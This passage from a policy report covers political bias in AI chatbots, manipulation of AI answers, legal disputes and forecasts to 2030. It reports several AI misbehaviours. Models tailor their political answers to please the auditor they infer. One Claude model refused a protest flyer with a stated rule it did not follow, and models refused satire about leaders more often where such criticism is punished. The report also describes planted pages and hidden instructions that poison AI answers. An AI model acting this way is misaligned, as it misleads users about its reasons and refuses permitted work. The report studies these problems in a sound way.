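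Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, although GPT-5 agreed with Claude's grades on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time. A more serious problem is that Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt telling it to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Graders can also disagree about what counts as help. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

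Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). When the researchers told a model to be neutral, people found its answers less slanted and trusted them more.

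People can perceive a true answer as partisan, and Hall said some facts and principles may need to outweigh perceptions of slant. Grimmer opposed regulating bias and told Fox Business in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that he doubted anyone could formulate a rule for doing so.

Two newer tests covered models from 2026. *The Washington Post*'s *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) based its questions on those from the Stanford study. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, while Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared how models wrote about matched subjects such as Obama and Reagan. It scored whether the two answers used a similar tone and, separately, whether they were helpful.

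| Company | Equal help for both sides (Anthropic) | Slant that people perceived (Stanford) | Arguments offered (Schaul) | Similar tone (Phan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | Close to neutral | Usually both sides | 40.5% |
| xAI | 96% | Second most left-leaning | More from the left on average | 25.2% and 47.4% (two models) |
| OpenAI | 89% | Most left-leaning | Nearly always only the left | 38.0% |

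Google did better than OpenAI on all four measures, though only narrowly on the last. Grok's results look contradictory because the tests measured different things. A model can write equally good essays for a Democrat and a Republican but still give a mostly liberal answer to someone who just asks whether to abolish the death penalty. The essays matter to a speechwriter, while the direct answer matters to a voter with no fixed opinion.

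### The answer depends on who is asking

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models on survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the 500 most divisive questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

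The change was much larger for the Republican, partly because the models already leaned left and had less room to move further left. But when the researchers asked the models which answer an unidentified user would want to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. They usually identified the user as a researcher or a pollster. A standard test may therefore partly measure how a model tailors its answers to please the kind of person who runs such tests. Törnberg and Schimmel still consider the default lean real, since users who reveal nothing about themselves get the left-leaning answers.

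*Framing the Narrative* (2026) found similar effects when it tested ten models on ten topics in three countries. The models' positions changed with a user's vocabulary as well as with stated beliefs. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that some of the reported left-wing lean comes from making a model choose between fixed answers, because the model it tested gave balanced replies to open-ended prompts. Fixed answers can't explain all of the lean, since the models in the Stanford study answered in their own words.

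Models can also treat parties unequally because they lack information. In *Polistemics* (2026), three models scored between 94% and 99% for each German party when they had good material about its positions. When the material was missing, Alibaba's Qwen scored 28 points lower for the left-wing party Die Linke than for the others. A model could therefore treat a small party worse because there are few pages about it, even if no one at the company has a view on the party.

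### When equal treatment and accuracy conflict

eWeek's *Anthropic* illustrates the paired method with two requests: argue that the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and argue that it weakens it. There is real evidence for both essays. The number of uninsured Americans fell after the law took full effect, for example, and premiums for people who bought their own insurance rose. Suppose a careful researcher would find six well-supported points for the law and four against it. (These numbers are invented, and could just as well be the other way round.)

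| How the model responds | Points for | Points against | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses every sound point | 6 | 4 | The essays look unequal |
| Makes the essays equally long | 6 | 6 | Two points against the law are weak or false |
| Uses the same number of sound points | 4 | 4 | The first essay leaves out good evidence |
| Adds the other side's case to each essay | 6, plus 4 in reply | 4, plus 6 in reply | Neither user gets the one-sided essay they asked for |

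A grader that looks only for equal depth could prefer the second response, which is the least accurate. The last response is balanced, but Phan and colleagues would mark it down as unhelpful. A company has to choose which fault to accept. The first response seems best to me in principle, because the difference comes from the evidence. But the company must then judge how strong the evidence is, and its critics will dispute that judgment.

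Some unequal pairs of answers can't be justified this way. Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and Islam in the same words. It wrote a ten-part attack on Christianity, but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a shorter critique that mostly blamed extremists and governments. The evidence about the two religions can't explain why the model applied a different rule to each. The researchers also showed that fairly little training can reduce such differences. After they trained a small open model on about 1,000 prompts, its score for similar tone rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, higher than any commercial model they tested.

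### Is a model's answer protected speech?

Lakier and Douek's argument against Missouri is strongest if the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. An American court first considered that question closely in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case and wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

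Later rulings have left the question open, and no American appeal court appears to have settled it. Lin's decision protected Anthropic's own public criticism of the government, and did not depend on whether Claude's answers are speech. The defamation cases against OpenAI and Google treat an AI answer as something a company can publish and be liable for, but that does not mean the answer is protected from the government. *Moody v. NetChoice* concerned other people's posts, and left open Justice Barrett's question about choices that a company hands over to an AI model.

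AI companies have reason to call an answer their own editorial choice when they face an official like Bailey, but to say that nobody chose the words when they face someone whom a chatbot has falsely called a criminal. Google was in a similar position when it called PageRank objective in public and a subjective opinion in court. An AI company that publishes detailed instructions for its model can more easily show that an answer reflects its editorial choices, but a plaintiff can use the same document to show that the company was responsible for the answer.

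## Which patterns recur, which do not, and what to expect by 2030

AI companies may describe their control over answers as inconsistently as Google described its control over rankings. The table compares the nine disputes to show what else has carried over from search. The last column gives the time from the first public complaint or campaign to a general rule, so a different starting point would change some of the figures.

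| Dispute | Contestant | Means | Company's first reply | Eventual rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocking and offensive results | Bloggers, campaigners, newspapers | Links, petitions, publicity | Google would not, or could not, edit by hand | Fix for Google bombs (2007); ranking by authority (2017) | 3; 13 |
| Search spam | SEO firms and their clients | Link farms, bought links, cheap articles | Google cut the seller's score and called the score an opinion | Penguin update against manipulative links (2012) | 10 |
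| GEO | Sellers and their agencies | Planted articles, self-ranking lists, hidden instructions | Google and OpenAI were working on it | Google's spam rules cover its AI answers (2026) | 3 |
| Propaganda | Pravda network, Russian state media | Bulk republishing, data voids | Google called the test questions unrepresentative | None | Open after 4 |
| Equal treatment | Comparison sites, publishers | Complaints to regulators, lawsuits | Google's changes served users | EU ban on self-preferencing (2024); British opt-out from AI answers (2026) | 14; under 1 |
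| Claims about individuals | People named in pages or answers | Privacy complaints, defamation suits | Google fought the order; OpenAI could not correct a birth date | Delisting on request (2014); nothing settled for AI | 5; open after 3 |
| State control | Russian and Chinese governments | Liability, registers, tests | Yandex talked officials out of it | Exemption for registered media (2017); Chinese rules on training data (2023) | 8; applies before launch |
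| Bias in search and social media | Politicians, users | Hearings, state laws, threats | The platforms denied any political aim | No duty of neutrality; feeds are editorial choices (2024) | 8 |
| Bias in AI models | Officials, users, researchers | Publicity, demands for records, procurement | Google admitted a tuning error; xAI blamed an employee | Two principles for federal purchases (2025) | 1½ |

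### What the disputes have in common

Companies often deny at first that they can choose what their systems show, then later publish rules for choosing. In 2004 Google told critics of the antisemitic site Jew Watch that it could not edit results, but by 2017 it was telling its raters which pages to mark down. AI companies drop the denial sooner, and it takes a different form, because a company can hardly claim that nobody wrote its system prompt. Google soon explained how it had tuned Gemini, and xAI blamed an employee rather than an algorithm before it published its prompts.

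Search King's case doesn't fit the pattern, because Google claimed from the start that it had the right to lower a site's score. Yandex doesn't fit either, because it kept attributing its rankings to an algorithm and never published its list of outlets. Its managers had more to fear from the government than from critics, so they gained nothing by being open.

Countermeasures usually move a trade elsewhere without ending it. Google's AI Overviews cut their citations of self-ranking lists by 38%, Rijo reported in October 2026, but sellers can also post on forums and other sites open to anyone. Mochizuki and colleagues, cited in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), found that user-generated content supplies around 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions. Later in October, Google extended its spam guidelines to a new category of user-generated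 spam (Montti, *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, 2026).

Russia's aggregator law is the exception, because it removed independent outlets from Yandex's headlines. A short list of approved sources excludes outsiders of every kind, including accurate ones, and most search and AI companies have not wanted to accept that.

A rule that settles one dispute often starts another. Google designed Panda to demote thin pages, and its effect on comparison sites became part of the Google Shopping case. Google's rule on site reputation led to an EU inquiry, Twitter's rule on hacked material led to the laptop dispute, and Gemini's tuning against stereotypes helped bring about an executive order. Delisting search results protected individuals but angered press freedom groups. The 2007 fix for Google bombs caused no comparable dispute, presumably because nobody earned money from the bombs.

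Rules also seem to arrive sooner for AI than they did for search, partly because only the AI disputes that ended quickly have an end date so far. If courts take until 2032 to settle who is liable for invented accusations, the average time for AI will be much closer to the average for search. The nine disputes were also all public. Companies and complainants settle many others quietly, so the table probably overstates how often a complaint becomes a long contest.

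### Seven differences that could break the analogy

*AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) argues for comparing technologies one property at a time, asking which consequences of each property follow from the mechanism itself and which depend on choices that companies and governments can still make. A search index points to a source, whereas a language model composes an answer from patterns blended across its training text. The paper concludes that the loss of a traceable source follows from the mechanism, and that citations only partly make up for it.

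That seems right for what a model learned in training but too pessimistic for retrieval, since the Fudan and Latvian researchers traced many answers through their links. The history of search should therefore be a better guide to fights over retrieval than to fights over training data.

The most visible difference from search is that the user gets one answer instead of a list. A search result in second place still gets some clicks, but a product that an AI answer leaves out may get none. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) adds that a seller can influence both the evidence a model reads and the answer it writes, while the user no longer inspects a ranked list with sponsored results. This makes paid influence more valuable. It also makes complaints about bias and defamation more likely, because the AI company produces the text itself.

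Model weights change slowly, which should discourage most sellers from targeting training data. A seller would wait months for a new model and then struggle to prove that the campaign had worked. Governments can wait longer. Slow updates also make removal requests harder to satisfy than they were in search.

Google was nearly always the target in fights over search, whereas several companies now compete in AI. If a campaign has an independent 30% chance of working on each of five AI services, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of working on at least one, but only about a 0.2% chance (0.3⁵) of working on all five. Competition makes it easier to influence some answer and much harder to control them all, though services that draw on the same websites will be manipulated together more often than in this example. Competition also makes equal-treatment laws harder to apply, because they mostly cover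 dominant firms. The EU is trying to increase competition further. In July 2026 it told Google to share search data and open its Android phone software to rival AI services, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026).

Because conversations are private and answers vary with the user, outsiders will take longer to notice manipulation or bias, and companies can more easily dismiss the examples outsiders find. European law may offset some of this. On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include assessing risks to elections and fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Approved researchers will also be able to request data. Vermeulen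 and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million Europeans who use ChatGPT's search are only part of its audience. It is unsettled whether the new duties cover chats that don't search the web.

Open weights weaken every remedy that depends on a company changing its product. Nobody can delist a person from a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Open-weight models also carry one government's restrictions into other countries, as Chinese models do.

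Some AI companies publish the values they want their models to follow, in much more detail than Google gave about ranking in the 2000s. This should shorten the stage of denial and lead to more arguments about how the values are worded and whether the models follow them.

Finally, a model can read a page and assess whether its claims are credible, which PageRank could not do. How much this matters depends on how manipulators respond.

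### Will better models end manipulation?

Optimists expect more discerning models to ignore planted pages. They can point to Li and colleagues' laboratory defence and to NPR's comparison, in which chatbots did better than the first page of search results.

Pessimists answer that better models also write better spam. Montti (2026), in *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected*, reports that Google's research shows why AI-generated spam is getting harder to catch and why filters that look only at a page's content may no longer be enough. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites a Cornell Tech paper on how hard it is to stop manipulation at its source.

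Manipulation can become more common even as models get better at resisting it, because sellers also consider what it costs. Suppose a place in an AI answer is worth $200 to a seller. A campaign that costs $100 and succeeds 60% of the time earns $20 on average. If a better model cuts the success rate to 20%, the same campaign loses $60. But if AI-written text also cuts the cost to $10, the campaign earns $30. With the lower success rate, users see fewer manipulated answers if the number of campaigns stays the same, but more if it more than triples.

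Good judgment also can't supply evidence that nobody has published. If a claim came from a data void, a better model might tell the user that it had found only one doubtful source. That would be a real improvement, but the model still couldn't cite a correction if none existed.

The most likely outcome is that hidden instructions and mass-produced posts stop working on well-covered subjects. Sellers would then turn to true but selective articles on trusted sites, and to subjects few others write about. Researchers could test this by giving successive models the same planted pages. If the pages lost influence as fast on obscure subjects as on familiar ones, the optimists would have the better case.

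### How well analogies and experts predict policy

Analogies help forecasters, though from a low starting point. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict decisions in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Other experts listed similar past cases and rated how closely each one matched, and an administrator derived a forecast from the outcomes of those cases. Those forecasts were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

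In a related study, unaided experts' high-confidence forecasts were less accurate than their low-confidence ones. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports 28% accuracy for the 68 high-confidence forecasts and 41% for the 35 low-confidence ones.

The closest test on technology policy found a smaller benefit from analogies. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014), 55 experts predicted the take-up of a laptop subsidy for students and of online-safety training for parents in an EU country. Using analogies improved accuracy by 8.4% over unaided judgment. The Delphi method, in which experts forecast anonymously in rounds with feedback, improved it by 27%. Face-to-face discussion improved it by 54.4%, but that figure comes from a single group of five people. Predicting how many students will accept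 a subsidy is also quite different from predicting which laws a government will pass.

Researchers don't agree on whether more analogies are better. *Forecasting the Effectiveness of Policy Implementation Strategies* (Savio, 2011) found that analogies improved forecasts of policy effects, but that how many an expert recalled made no apparent difference.

Past results are a reason for caution about longer forecasts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe earlier work in which experts struggled to predict policy changes better than a simple extrapolation of past rates. In their own small study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, specialists did better than other forecasters on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Accuracy on both topics fell as forecasts extended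 further into the future.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports similar results from a larger tournament in 2022. On the 38 questions that have resolved, neither subject experts nor superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) individually beat a rule that extended the current trend. Both groups also badly underestimated AI. It reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, while experts had given 8.6%. These results are a reason to stay close to past rates when predicting what courts and regulators will do, and not to count on AI remaining bad at something.

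Published forecasts on influence over AI answers are scarce. The closest one appears to be in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government used export controls against two Anthropic models. This didn't count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released them.

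A small difference in wording can decide whether a forecast comes true. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that many old long-range forecasts are hard to check because they are imprecise.

### Ten forecasts

The following forecasts are this reference's own judgments. Each deadline is the end of the year shown.

| Forecast | Probability | Deadline | Disputes behind it | What would show it wrong |
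|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GEO vendors can still get an invented subject cited by a leading AI service | 90% | 2028 | Search spam, GEO | A published test buys from three established vendors and gets no citation within a month |
| 2. A US, British or EU authority penalises a company for secretly planting promotion in AI answers | 50% | 2029 | Search spam, GEO | No authority announces a penalty |
| 3. Researchers show that deliberately planted pages changed a commercial model's answers on an obscure subject with web search off | 80% | 2029 | Propaganda, state control | No study shows this, or only with search on |
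| 4. Planted pages reverse the usual answer of two leading companies' models on a widely covered political question with search off | 5% | 2030 | Google bombs, propaganda | A company or an independent study documents a reversal |
| 5. At least two more US state attorneys general or federal agencies formally demand records about political slant in AI answers | 85% | 2028 | Both bias disputes | Fewer than two such demands become public |
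| 6. A final US judgment orders a company to change the political answers of its public model | 3% | 2030 | Search spam, both bias disputes | A court issues such a judgment |
| 7. The EU designates ChatGPT as a gatekeeper's service under the Digital Markets Act | 45% | 2029 | Equal treatment | The Commission makes no such designation |
| 8. An EU or British authority finds that a company unlawfully favoured its own services in AI answers | 30% | 2030 | Equal treatment | No authority publishes such a finding |
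| 9. An EU privacy regulator rules that a false AI answer about a person broke the duty of accuracy | 60% | 2029 | Claims about individuals | No regulator publishes such a ruling |
| 10. A country other than China requires AI companies to exclude training sources because of their political content | 65% | 2029 | State control | No such rule is in force |

The first two forecasts differ because Google, rather than governments, has done most of the policing of search spam. If the chance that some authority acts is 20% each year, the chance that at least one acts within three years is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The yearly chance could easily be higher, because consumer agencies have their own powers over deceptive advertising.

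Forecasts 3 and 4 rest on the contrast between "miserable failure" and "president", since planted pages have far less competition on an obscure subject.

A demand for records takes an official little effort and attracts publicity even if the legal theory is weak, as Missouri's did. A court order is much less likely, since the Supreme Court has treated the ranking of posts as editorial judgment, but it remains possible because no appeal court has decided whether a chatbot's answer is protected speech. A company quietly changing its answers to please officials is more likely than a court order, but it makes a poor forecast because outsiders might never be able to confirm it.

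Vermeulen and Lemoine think a gatekeeper designation for ChatGPT "no longer looks far-fetched", provided OpenAI meets the thresholds. American trade pressure could delay a designation, although it did not stop the EU from fining Google in July 2026 (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). Forecast 8 has a lower probability because the July decision made no finding about AI Overviews, and an investigation would have to prove why a model preferred one product to another.

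The privacy forecast would be higher if regulators worked faster, but the first noyb complaint against OpenAI has been pending since April 2024. Russia is the obvious candidate for forecast 10, because it could extend its rule for news aggregators to training data.

If the probabilities are sound, about five of the ten events should happen. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is a stricter check. It is the average squared difference between each probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Somebody who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, while these forecasts should score about 0.16 if their probabilities are right. Ten forecasts are too few to judge firmly, and several could fail together, for example if Congress passed a law that overrode the states or American pressure led the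 EU to stop enforcing its platform rules.

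## How AI companies could prepare

If the forecasts are roughly right, AI companies will get more demands for records about political slant, and vendors will keep getting invented subjects into AI models' answers. Search and social media companies built several institutions to deal with similar pressure, usually after a scandal. An AI company could adopt some of them almost unchanged but would have to change others a lot.

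### Publishing the rules and the requests

Google first published the full guidelines for its search raters in 2015. About 16,000 contractors use the document, which is more than 150 pages long, to judge whether a page is reliable and useful. Publishing it took Google almost no extra work, because the raters needed it anyway. Outsiders could then compare versions, and in 2017 they saw that Google had told raters to mark down hoaxes. They still can't measure how much the ratings changed any ranking.

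AI companies have similar documents, the instructions that people and models follow when they grade answers in post-training. These show what a company actually rewards, which readers can't learn from a published statement of values because it describes only what the company hopes for. Releasing the grading instructions for disputed subjects would take little effort.

Google has also published counts of government removal requests since 2010. Lumen, a database at Harvard University, stores copies of removal requests that Google and some other companies send it voluntarily. In 2016 Jennifer Urban and colleagues used it to study copyright requests, and found reasons to doubt the validity of nearly 30% of them. In 2022 Lumen identified almost 34,000 requests that looked like an organised attempt to suppress critical news articles. Somebody would copy an article to another site, give the copy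 an earlier date, and accuse the original of infringing copyright. Counts alone would not have revealed either problem. A database can also store requests to AI companies, even if they concern a tone or a subject to avoid instead of a page.

Campaigners and academics wrote the Santa Clara Principles in 2018. They asked platforms to publish the number of posts they removed, notify each affected user, and let users appeal to someone who hadn't made the first decision. The principles were voluntary, and many companies that endorsed them never followed them fully. EU law later made notice and appeal compulsory for online platforms. Notice is harder for an AI company, because the person an answer harms may not be a user. Nobody notified Brian Hood when ChatGPT users received answers falsely stating that he had been to prison. An appeal route for AI answers therefore has to be open to people without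 accounts.

### What Meta's Oversight Board changed

Meta's Oversight Board selected its first cases in October 2020. Its 20 members make binding decisions on whether Meta must restore or remove particular posts. They also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta can reject these recommendations but must respond within 60 days. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both Board members, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that it has issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

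The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that Instagram posts using an Iranian protest slogan rose by 29% across the same accounts, groups and pages after the Board ruled that the slogan was political rhetoric. The slogan can mean "down with Khamenei" or "death to Khamenei". The report also found that widely viewed posts containing the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly, "martyr") rose by 19.5% after Meta relaxed its treatment of the word. Neither figure has a comparison group, so events in the region may explain part of the increase.

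Meta's changes to how it handles government requests are more useful to an AI company. Meta now tells users when it removed a post because a government asked, and names the government body unless the law forbids it. It also has a standard set of questions for officials who make these requests. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over one year.

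All this was expensive. Meta initially put $130 million into the Board's trust and added $150 million in 2022, or about $1.4 million for each of the first 200 decisions, though the money also paid for policy advice and research. Shopifreaks' *Meta commits additional $13M to keep Oversight Board running through 2028* (2026) reports that Meta committed another $13 million in 2026. The Board's co-chair Carozza presented this as a renewed commitment in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. But Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, has been referring fewer cases, and may stop paying after 2028. Meta doesn't have to contribute more under the trust, though it can't take back money it has already put in.

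The Board's power over Meta's larger decisions is also limited, and no other company has joined it. The Board could criticise Meta's decision to end American fact-checking but could not stop it. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Board faulted Meta for removing posts about the "No Kings" protests and Brazil's election. Meta blamed the removals on technical glitches.

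A ruling that one post must stay up is hard to apply to a model that words its answer differently each time. The Board's work on rules and notices would be easier to apply.

### What European law will require of ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act requires any search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of its service every year, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. Breaches can cost a company up to 6% of its global turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*. The law firm Slaughter and May counts 28 services under these rules, including search engines and large platforms.

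ChatGPT joined them in August 2026. A European Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can send users to websites. The source said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is. Two chatbots that give similar answers could therefore have different duties if only one is built into a social network.

OpenAI's extra duties don't begin until January 2027, so nobody can judge their effect yet. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites sources, and how this affects publishers. Approved researchers can already request data from Google, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to study whether AI Overviews take visitors from news sites. Other researchers can request data that is publicly accessible on the service, but a chatbot may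 have little of it because most conversations are private.

Enforcement can change a product, though the changes may be small. *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Meta agreed to let Europeans report illegal content in two clicks and avoided a fine. The Digital Services Act's appeal rights mainly protect people whose own posts or accounts a platform restricts, and they don't clearly help someone described in an AI answer.

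### What AI companies publish now

A behaviour specification is a published document stating how a company wants its model to behave. OpenAI's version, the Model Spec, ranks instructions from OpenAI, application developers and users in a chain of command. It also includes a section headed "Assume an objective point of view", which TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* describes. One of the goals behind the Model Spec is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate". OpenAI says these goals are not direct instructions to the model. Still, that goal could justify a concession to an angry official, and readers can't tell from the Model Spec whether anyone has made one.

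Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, explains the values the company wants Claude to have. Lawfare points out that Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude, not as a charter of rights for users. Nossel, in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, objects that it offers users no appeal, remedy or outside review. She belongs to the Oversight Board, which might gain if AI companies wanted a similar body, but she describes the gap accurately. A comment from the University of Oxford (2026) adds that the new version omits the 2023 version's reference to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

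xAI's published system prompts are more concrete but reveal nothing about training. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 members of the public what principles or answers they prefer. These exercises can improve a rule, but they don't help a person contest an answer. Both companies also report on propagandists who use their models to write material. Those reports mostly concern misuse by customers, and don't give a regular account of attempts to change what the models say.

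The biggest gap is in reporting on governments. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, an earlier report by OpenAI, and Anthropic.

| Company and period | Requests for account details | Requests for users' content | Emergency requests | Requests to change answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | No figure |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | No figure |
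| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 | No figure |

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that the company received no orders from EU authorities that year. But the report counts only legally binding orders, so it would not include a complaint that an official made by phone. None of these documents shows how a model's answers on a disputed subject changed between versions.

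In a July 2026 test for the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers in Australia asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places. The models refused 14% of requests about places that tolerate such criticism and 34% about places that punish it. One Claude model declined to make a flyer about Taiwan's president on the grounds that it could not target "specific political figures". It made one about Donald Trump in all five attempts, so its explanation would have misled users about the rule it was following.

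The researchers could not tell whether the pattern came from training text, post-training or pressure. They also tested only in English and through developer interfaces. A company with a complete record of outside requests could at least check whether pressure was the cause.

### Six steps, most urgent first

| Step | When | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A team for answer manipulation | Now | How quickly planted test pages stop affecting answers |
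| 2. A log of outside requests | Within a month | Totals every six months, including refusals |
| 3. Separation of sales from answers | Before the next advertising or licensing deal | A partner's share of citations before and after the deal |
| 4. A correction and appeal route | Within six months | Reply times and the share of decisions reversed |
| 5. Standing audits in several languages | Before each major release | Results for the same questions in each language |
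| 6. Written rules for disputed questions | Within a year | Grading instructions, with dated changes |

AI companies should start with the team that counters manipulation, because vendors are already getting their content into models' answers. The team should plant harmless test pages, as the Fudan researchers did, and share its findings with other companies, since vendors often target several services at once.

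A log of requests to change a model's answers takes little work to keep, but nobody can reconstruct one later from memory. Each entry should record who asked, what they wanted, any threat or favour they mentioned, who decided and what changed. The log should include phone calls, and requests from the company's own executives and investors. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* failed partly because they couldn't connect officials' complaints to particular removals, and a log would help to establish such connections. It would also help people sue the company, because it would prove when staff learned that an answer was false. Lawyers may advise against keeping it for that reason, although complainants keep copies of their letters anyway.

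Staff who sell advertisements, negotiate licences or manage government contracts should have no power over grading, source selection or corrections. This separation matters more now that OpenAI is opening ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe. If a magazine's share of citations about headphones rises from 10% to 30% after it signs a licence, someone outside the sales team should find out whether better access to its articles explains the increase.

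Auditors need to test in several languages because the results can differ a lot between them. The Latvian study found far more citations of hostile state sources in Russian than in Latvian. According to Fortune (2026), two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favorable to Beijing when researchers questioned them in Chinese rather than English. Auditors should also ask each question with web search on and off, and repeat the test after every substantial change.

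Written rules come last because the earlier steps supply the cases that a good rule must cover. But a company shouldn't wait for perfect wording before publishing its rules. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement about AI companies that "surreptitiously" train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers this premise speculative. Even so, a company that has published its rule and its reasons is harder to accuse of acting secretly.

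### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose the mayor of the town that had lead in its water is running for re-election. An aide phones the AI company's sales manager and complains that the assistant tells voters she hid the test results. The aide wants the company to delete the claim, stop citing the local newspaper, and say the water is safe. He mentions that the council will soon decide whether to renew its contract with the company.

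The sales manager logs the whole call, including the remark about the contract, but the correction team receives the complaint without it. A tester then asks about the mayor 100 times in the town's two main languages, half with web search on and half with it off. With search on, 18 of 50 answers say she hid the results, though the article they cite says only that she received them in January and published them in April. With search off, four of 50 answers make the accusation, and several say the old pipes are still in place.

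| What the mayor wants | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim that she hid the results | Granted | The cited article doesn't support it |
| Stop citing the newspaper | Refused | Its report is accurate and concerns her public role |
| State that the water is safe | Refused | The assistant will give the latest test result and its date instead |

Blocking her name would also hide the accurate report about the delay, so the company instead adds a check that stops the assistant from accusing any named person of concealment unless the cited page does. The assistant will always search the web when asked about officials' conduct, because the faulty claim may remain in the model's weights. The team tests the change on 300 questions about other officials from several parties to see whether it makes accurate answers worse.

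The tester then asks about the mayor 200 more times and finds no false accusations, though the rate may still be above zero. If 1.5% of answers still made the false accusation, the tester would have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 200 answers (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the company can fairly say the rate is probably below 1.5%.

The company writes to the mayor and the newspaper and gives both 14 days to appeal to an outside reviewer. The mayor appeals the second decision and loses. The company then publishes the request, the remark about the contract, the test results and the reasons. It names her because she complained as an officeholder. If the engineer whom the newspaper wrongly blamed had complained, the company would publish a summary without his name.

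A month would be a reasonable time to resolve most complaints, but not one that arrives a week before the vote. In that case the company should correct the unsupported claim within a day or two and finish the wider tests afterwards.

### Manipulation, scale and cover

Manipulators would read whatever a company published. SEO firms studied Google's rater guidelines and advised clients to add author biographies so that they would look more expert. But the risk of manipulation depends on what the company discloses. A seller learns little from a rule against unsupported accusations compared with the cut-off score of a spam filter. The company can publish its rules, requests and decisions while keeping its detection methods secret. Outside auditors should still see those methods, because the 2024 leak showed that Google's public account of its use of clicks had been unreliable.

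A more practical worry is that most people who appeal may never get a ruling. The Oversight Board received almost 400,000 appeals in 2023 and issued 53 decisions, Social Media Today reports, or about one for every 7,500 appeals. The board deliberately picks cases that could affect many others.

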